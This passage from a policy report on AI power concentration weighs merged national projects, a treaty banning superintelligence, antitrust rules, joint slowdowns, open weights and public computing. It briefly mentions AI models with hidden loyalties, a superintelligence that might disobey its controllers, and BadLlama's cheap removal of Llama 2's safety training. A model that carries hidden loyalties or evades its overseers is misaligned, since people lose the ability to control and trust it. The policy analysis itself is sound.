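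The effect on security is also uncertain. A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend, but this advantage could disappear if the project were so large that it had more staff and buildings than several small ones combined, since thieves can get in through those too. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to protect model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which would try harder to steal them.

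They see no reason in principle why the US government couldn't protect several companies, though they say they are not security experts. The paper on the allied partnership says protection against foreign spies might involve cramped, windowless rooms, checks on employees' finances and families, and a ban on personal devices. It says companies would probably accept such rules only if their competitors had to follow them too. A law could require that of every company without merging them.

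Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. It would remove rivals and bring the project closer to the US government, since a president has limited time and could deal more closely with one project than with five. The law could restrict the project to the first stage of training and to safety tests, and let many companies adapt and sell its models. It could also ban the project from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies. But someone would have to keep enforcing these limits, whereas the risk of losing customers restrains a company that has competitors. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a plan robust enough to stop a powerful project from ignoring its limits.

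Governments could instead keep several projects and limit how far any one gets ahead. The note suggests making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader could also have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute, which is compute adjusted for improvements in training methods.

The authors prefer several projects partly because they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent should care more about gaining time for safety work, if a merger really would provide it. Forethought's 2026 proposal tentatively favours an international project, partly because allies worried about their own security would insist on checks against a dictatorship in the leading country. That argument is much stronger if allies can block decisions than if Washington only consults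 them. The proposal's author has since become more hesitant, partly because companies might solve the alignment problem for ordinary commercial reasons.

### A ban as an ownership rule

A treaty could also forbid anyone from owning the most advanced AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define superintelligence in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks developers are not on track to make such systems safe.

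Scher and colleagues' draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. The draft would also ban research that makes training much more efficient, because otherwise developers might eventually be able to train dangerous models without exceeding the limit. The rules would have to apply everywhere, because they estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

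Companies would still own their chips but would lose much of their control over how to run them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building that inspectors could enter. People could keep using existing models, which would favour incumbents. Companies that had trained models with more compute than the limit allows could go on selling them, while a newcomer could not legally use as much compute to catch up.

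An executive council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that sets the limits. The head of that body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Both countries would also have to approve each monitored training run, through inspectors at the site.

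The council would have to agree before anyone could inspect a suspected secret site, so either power could block an inspection of its own territory. The other could still use its intelligence agencies to investigate. Other countries would have no veto unless they joined the council. In Bovens's terms, the two strongest powers would hold everyone else to account but would be accountable only to each other.

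Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the monitoring to control their citizens, but think the present course is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control it, which would be an extreme concentration of power. This assumes the system would obey those people, which Scher and colleagues think is unlikely with current methods.

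### Who could lift the ban

Under the draft's rules, either the United States or China could veto a higher training limit even if researchers had made advanced AI safe. A country that expected to lose a renewed race would have a reason to veto it. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a several-year record of solving alignment problems and broadly agree that their methods work for superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop the technology. Governments would still have to settle who owned that project when the ban ended.

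Earlier treaties give little guidance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed weapons and environmental agreements and found none that set criteria for ending the whole treaty. The agreements mainly cover what happens when one country wants to leave.

Finke recommends a ban for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. A frontier data centre has taken as little as four months to build, so this notice period would give members time to respond if a country outside the treaty began building one. But the short notice period also limits how much the treaty can restrain a government that has changed its mind.

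Whoever writes the conditions will come under pressure. Finke expects companies to try to meet them only on paper, and warns that others may try to prolong the ban after it has stopped being useful. An organisation whose budget and authority come from the ban also has a reason to prolong it. One remedy is to have a different body judge whether members have met the conditions.

Another option is to make the ban expire unless the council renews it. That would prevent either power from prolonging the ban alone, but would let either one end it by refusing to renew. When two countries must agree on every change, the one that prefers the default can keep it by blocking changes.

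## Competition law, open models and public computing

Governments can try to keep many separate organisations able to build and run good models, whereas an international project or treaty would put decisions about frontier AI in one body and divide the votes inside it. Three tools each disperse power over a different layer of the industry. Competition law can stop a company from buying its rivals or shutting them out, developers can publish their weights, and a state can pay for computing power that universities couldn't afford.

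### Lawsuits after the harm

US competition law, or *antitrust*, works mostly through lawsuits. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids companies from conspiring to restrain trade. It also forbids *monopolisation*, which means gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals rather than by offering a better product. The Clayton Act of 1914 lets the government block a merger that may substantially lessen competition.

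These cases take years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020. In August 2024 a judge found that Google had illegally kept its monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default, and he chose remedies in September 2025. By then chatbots were competing with search engines, so the remedies cover AI too. Google may not sign exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, and it must share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, which may include AI companies that offer search. The government had also asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but it dropped that request in March 2025. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

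The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, fared worse against Meta. In 2020 it sued to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. A judge ruled in November 2025 that the FTC had not shown Meta still had a monopoly, because people now spent so much time on TikTok and YouTube.

Stucke and Ezrachi argue in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that fines and years-long cases don't restore competition, and that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it. The Meta case supports them on timing, since a challenge in 2012 would have raised a simpler question. But it also supports the view that markets correct themselves, because TikTok became a serious rival without a court's help.

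### Partnerships that escape merger law

Cloud companies have mostly bought minority stakes in AI developers rather than buying them outright, which makes merger law hard to apply. In January 2025 FTC staff published a study of three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received rights to part of the developers' revenue or equity, and some rights to be consulted, control certain decisions or be an exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partner's cloud. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but they worried that the partnerships could deprive other developers of compute and engineers, make it harder to change clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers' business.

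British and European authorities asked whether such deals counted as mergers at all.

| Authority | Deal | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Microsoft hired most of the start-up Inflection's staff and licensed its models | a merger, but harmless (September 2024) |
| UK | Amazon and Anthropic | not reviewable, as Anthropic's UK business was too small (September 2024) |
| UK | Google and Anthropic | not reviewable, as Google had no "material influence" (November 2024) |
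| UK | Microsoft and OpenAI | not reviewable, as Microsoft's influence had not become control (March 2025) |
| EU | Microsoft and OpenAI | not reviewable, as Microsoft had not gained lasting control (2024) |

After the finding on Inflection, a company can't avoid review in Britain simply by hiring a rival's staff instead of buying the rival. The other findings show the limits of looking for control through shares or influence over the board, since suppliers without votes can also have power over a developer. Anthropic has grown so much that the size test would probably no longer exempt a new deal with Amazon.

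The Clayton Act offers another partial protection by banning a person from serving on the boards of two competitors, where they could learn each company's plans and discourage competition. After OpenAI's board crisis, Microsoft took a seat as an observer, who hears the same confidential information as directors but cannot vote. It gave up the seat in July 2024 while regulators were examining the partnership. The ban names directors and officers, so it is uncertain whether it covers observers.

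### The case for rules in advance

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues that lawsuits alone will fail because the Supreme Court has made several kinds of case hard to win. If a cloud company sold below cost to ruin a rival, the rival would have to show that the company was likely to recover its losses later. If the company charged AI developers high prices for computing while keeping its own AI products cheap, a 2009 ruling suggests that it would usually have no duty to treat those developers fairly. The Court has also been sceptical of the *essential facilities* doctrine, under which a monopolist has to share something that its competitors need and can't reproduce.

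Victims may not want to sue anyway: a developer whose model runs on Amazon's servers, for example, has good reason to avoid a legal dispute with Amazon. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore favour rules that lawmakers have long applied to railways, telephone networks and electricity.

*Structural separation* bars one company from owning two linked lines of business. In 1906 Congress stopped railways from carrying most goods they had a stake in, so that they could not favour their own coal over a competitor's. A similar rule for AI could stop cloud companies from owning model developers. Google would have to split its cloud business from Gemini. Amazon and Google would also have to give up their shares in Anthropic, together worth about $420 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. They could distribute the shares to their own shareholders to avoid a huge sale.

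*Equal access* rules let a company keep both businesses but require it to give outside customers the same terms as its own teams. Suppose a cloud company charges everyone, including its own AI team, $4 an hour for a chip that costs $2 to run. The team's payment never leaves the company, so the company's cost is $2 while a rival's is $4. A regulator would have to examine the accounts and perhaps set the price. During a shortage, it would also have to decide who gets chips first. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation partly because it is easier to enforce, since a regulator need only check whether a company owns the forbidden business. But a separated cloud company could still overcharge a developer or refuse to serve it, so they think the two rules work best together.

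Equal access can conflict with safety. A cloud company that must serve every customer needs permission to turn away one that appears to be building a weapon, and it might use that permission against a competitor. A regulator could require the company to give written reasons and let the customer appeal quickly.

*Interoperability* rules make it easier to switch suppliers. When phone companies had to let customers keep their numbers, switching became much easier. Similar rules could require cloud companies to support common technical standards, so that a developer could train a model on one cloud and run it on another. This would help more with clouds than with models, because customers can already switch models much more easily than developers can switch clouds.

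### Whether advance rules would freeze the industry

Critics reply that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules, which might lock in the industry's structure at the time they were written or forbid a combination of businesses that later proved useful. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that the technology changes much faster than the structure of the industry. They also describe the *Collingridge dilemma*, in which governments at first know too little about a technology to regulate it well, but by the time they know enough, the companies are powerful enough to resist.

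Events in the two years since they wrote have both supported and weakened their argument. Amazon, Microsoft and Google still lead in cloud computing. But Anthropic now matches OpenAI in revenue, and it rents some of its compute from SpaceX, which was not a significant cloud provider in 2024. A rule naming the three cloud companies would have missed SpaceX. Regulators could instead cover any company with a large share of rented AI compute, so that the rule would apply to new providers as they grew.

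Separation also has a downside that would be hard to reverse. Google designs its own AI chips, which are among the few serious alternatives to Nvidia's, and it can afford to develop them partly because its own models use so many. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that combining chips and clouds may have benefits and would not separate those two layers yet. Their stronger proposal, separating clouds from models, would remove some of the industry's richest investors. Equal-access and interoperability rules look like safer first steps because a regulator can relax them if they fail.

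The European Union's Digital Markets Act already imposes duties in advance on "gatekeepers", very large digital platforms that businesses need to reach customers. The act has no separate category for AI models, so the European Commission has to regulate them through listed services such as search engines, operating systems and cloud computing. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for their cloud services, even though these don't meet the act's usual numerical thresholds. It aimed to finish within about a year. In January 2026 it began specifying how Google must give rival AI assistants the same access to Android phones that Gemini has, and how Google must share search data, including with chatbot companies.

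### When rivals agree to slow down

Competition law is meant to make companies compete, and with frontier AI that can be dangerous. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Any of them could have slowed down alone, but Huamani and Chan (2026) write in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that competition drives much of the laboratories' progress, so their proposals depended on collaboration and some government regulation.

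Six days after the essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claims that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that customers would get less for their money. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to what their complaint calls "collective restraint" (quoted in Huamani, 2026), which they trace to a July statement by senior staff of several laboratories.

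The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. Companies that make similar announcements have not necessarily agreed to anything, since each may have changed its mind after reading the others' announcements. But if executives privately agreed on how long to wait before training larger models, the case would be much stronger. Winning plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, so even a doubtful claim might discourage cooperation.

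Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. Courts treat price-fixing as automatically illegal and judge many other agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing their harms to competition against their benefits to it. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence, holding that the Sherman Act doesn't let companies argue that competition itself is dangerous. An agreement among AI companies not to train a larger model until next summer resembles the engineers' ban. Sharing a method for detecting hidden loyalties in AI models is different because it restrains no company and may improve every company's product.

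### How to permit cooperation without sheltering a cartel

Amodei asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Companies already have several legal ways to coordinate on safety, as Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

| Route | What it permits | Protection |
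|---|---|---|
| Joint lobbying | asking for a law that binds everyone | strong, as the Constitution protects petitions |
| Letter from an antitrust agency | a plan that the companies describe in advance | the agency says it doesn't intend to sue, but customers still can |
| Registered research venture | joint research and testing | courts apply the rule of reason and don't triple damages |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | a plan that the government sponsors for national defence | a defence against antitrust claims |
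| New exemption from Congress | whatever the law allows | depends on the law |

The Defense Production Act is the closest existing model for a supervised slowdown. Before companies can coordinate under the act, the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The government used such agreements during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment. Congress intended the act to increase production, so nobody has tested whether it could cover an agreement to produce less.

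The earlier entry model shows why companies might want an exemption even if it did nothing for safety. Five developers each have revenue of $11.1 billion and spend $10 billion on training, so their combined profit is $5.6 billion. If they all agree to skip one round of training and customers keep paying for existing models, their combined profit rises to $55.6 billion. A developer that skipped the round alone would risk losing its customers. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a cartel from a responsible pause.

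Carmakers have used cooperation to avoid competing on pollution control. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American manufacturers of using a joint research programme to delay equipment that reduced air pollution, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The European case shows that an exemption from US competition law would not fully protect companies that sell worldwide, since they could still face penalties abroad.

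Politicians who distrust the companies have similar worries. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give them an antitrust exemption. Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were asking for protection from new competitors. The combination is worrying because a cartel needs to keep newcomers out, and a licensing rule could do that. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption that companies sought from Congress and regulators as broad, whereas Amodei had called for a narrow one.

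*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and argues for structured safety talks instead. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year.

In mid-November, antitrust experts were still debating whether companies needed an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of an unnamed group of experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but wanted the agencies to publish guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for standards that limit competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't say how many people answered, so this is only a rough guide to expert opinion.

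Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results, security warnings and ways to detect dangerous behaviour. A joint pause needs firmer limits. An official should set its length and publish the terms, which should be the same for newcomers and incumbents. The permission should not cover prices, wages, customers or chip purchases, and it should expire unless someone outside the industry renews it. Developers should also have to show what they did with the time, because the public gains little if a company saves $10 billion on training and spends none of it on safety.

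Supervision could let a president reward or punish developers by granting or withdrawing the exemption. A Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. A law requiring every frontier developer to slow down would avoid much of this risk, because companies that obey a statute don't need to agree with one another.

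### What open weights disperse

When a model's weights are open, anyone who can afford the chips can run it, and many organisations can afford them. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. At one byte each, they take up 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 13 chips. A cluster of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a hospital group or a small country could afford. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released a month later, runs on a single H100.

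A user with a copy doesn't depend on the developer's prices or goodwill. Narechania and Sitaraman nonetheless think that people expect too much of open models as a remedy for concentration:

- Openness varies. Some developers publish weights but not training data, and some licences forbid uses that would threaten the developer.
- Open models still need chips and clouds, which a few companies control.
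- Cloud companies can profit from other people's open work. In 2019 Amazon launched a database service based on MongoDB, an open-source product, and competed with the company behind it.
- A dominant company can use openness to extend its power. Google made its Android phone software open source, yet Android and Apple's iOS are still the only two serious choices.

Narechania and Sitaraman also thought open models might quickly fall behind closed ones, but the best open models have stayed about half a year behind. Open models have done much worse commercially. DeepSeek's tiny share of revenue suggests that most paying customers want the best model, or want someone else to run the model.

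Open weights also leave the developer in control of the next model. Someone who downloads Kimi K2 can modify it but can't afford to train its successor, which Moonshot AI may keep secret. Open weights therefore protect users from losing the abilities they already have, but not from a small group keeping much stronger ones to itself.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs its own model can correct it, refuse a dangerous customer or withdraw it. Once the company publishes the weights, it can no longer do any of these things. Safety training then offers little protection, because users can remove it. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping the model's general abilities.

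The value of waiting to publish a model's weights depends on how likely a hidden danger is. As an invented example, suppose that publishing would bring the public $100 million of benefits a month, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model has an unnoticed ability that would lead to $100 billion of harm. Three more months of testing would find that ability half the time. Waiting would cost $300 million in lost benefits and prevent $500 million of harm on average, so the developer should wait. If the chance of a hidden danger were below 0.6 per cent, it should publish immediately. A model that answers customers' questions well may therefore still need more testing before its weights go public. In the meantime, the developer can offer the model as a service, which it can withdraw.

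Keeping weights secret has dangers too. A thief may steal them, and outsiders have less chance of finding a hidden loyalty in a model they can't examine. If an equally capable open model already exists, releasing another adds much less risk. A reasonable rule would therefore depend on what a model adds to the abilities already available. Developers could publish older models freely but hold back any that would help many more people do something dangerous, such as make a biological weapon. This would leave the newest abilities concentrated for a time, so outside access to the closed models would matter more.

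### Public computers and public models

A *public option* is a service that a government offers alongside private ones. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a public cloud, which would give researchers an alternative to the large companies and put some pressure on their prices. Several European governments have paid for large computers that can train AI, though scientists also use them for other work.

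| Computer | Nvidia chips | Compared with OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 | Time to train a model with 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 | 1.4% | 4 months |
| Alps, Switzerland | about 10,750 | 0.6% | 9 months |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | 0.3% | 17 months |

The last column assumes that each chip, roughly equal to an H100, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and that the whole machine works only on training. JUPITER could in principle train a model that reached California's threshold for frontier AI, but this would take four months, during which climate scientists and other users could not use the machine. OpenAI could do the same training in under two days if it used all its chips.

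Public computers are large enough for testing models, studying how they work and training smaller ones. Swiss universities used the Alps supercomputer to train Apertus, which they released in September 2025 along with its training data and code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of California's threshold. Apertus was well behind the frontier, but outsiders can check how it was trained, unlike most open-weight models.

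Governments have planned more public computing. In 2025 the European Commission proposed helping to pay for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. California's frontier AI act set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Since January 2024, the US government has run a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that if such a programme mainly rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, it will strengthen the companies it is meant to provide an alternative to. All three computers in the table also depend on Nvidia's chips.

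| Tool | Power it disperses | Power it leaves concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Separating clouds from developers | cloud companies' influence over developers | chips and frontier training |
| Equal access to clouds | use of computing power | ownership of clouds and chips |
| Open weights | running and changing existing models | chips, clouds and training the next model |
| Public computing | research and independent testing | chips, frontier training and most commercial services |
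| Public models | a basic service that no company can withdraw | the most capable models |

A public computer gives power to whoever decides which projects may use it. A minister who controlled that choice could favour friendly universities or refuse time to researchers who had embarrassed the government. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that universities, nonprofits and the government could own a research cloud as a cooperative, controlled by its users. No single member could then cut off the others, although the government would still have considerable power if it paid most of the bills.
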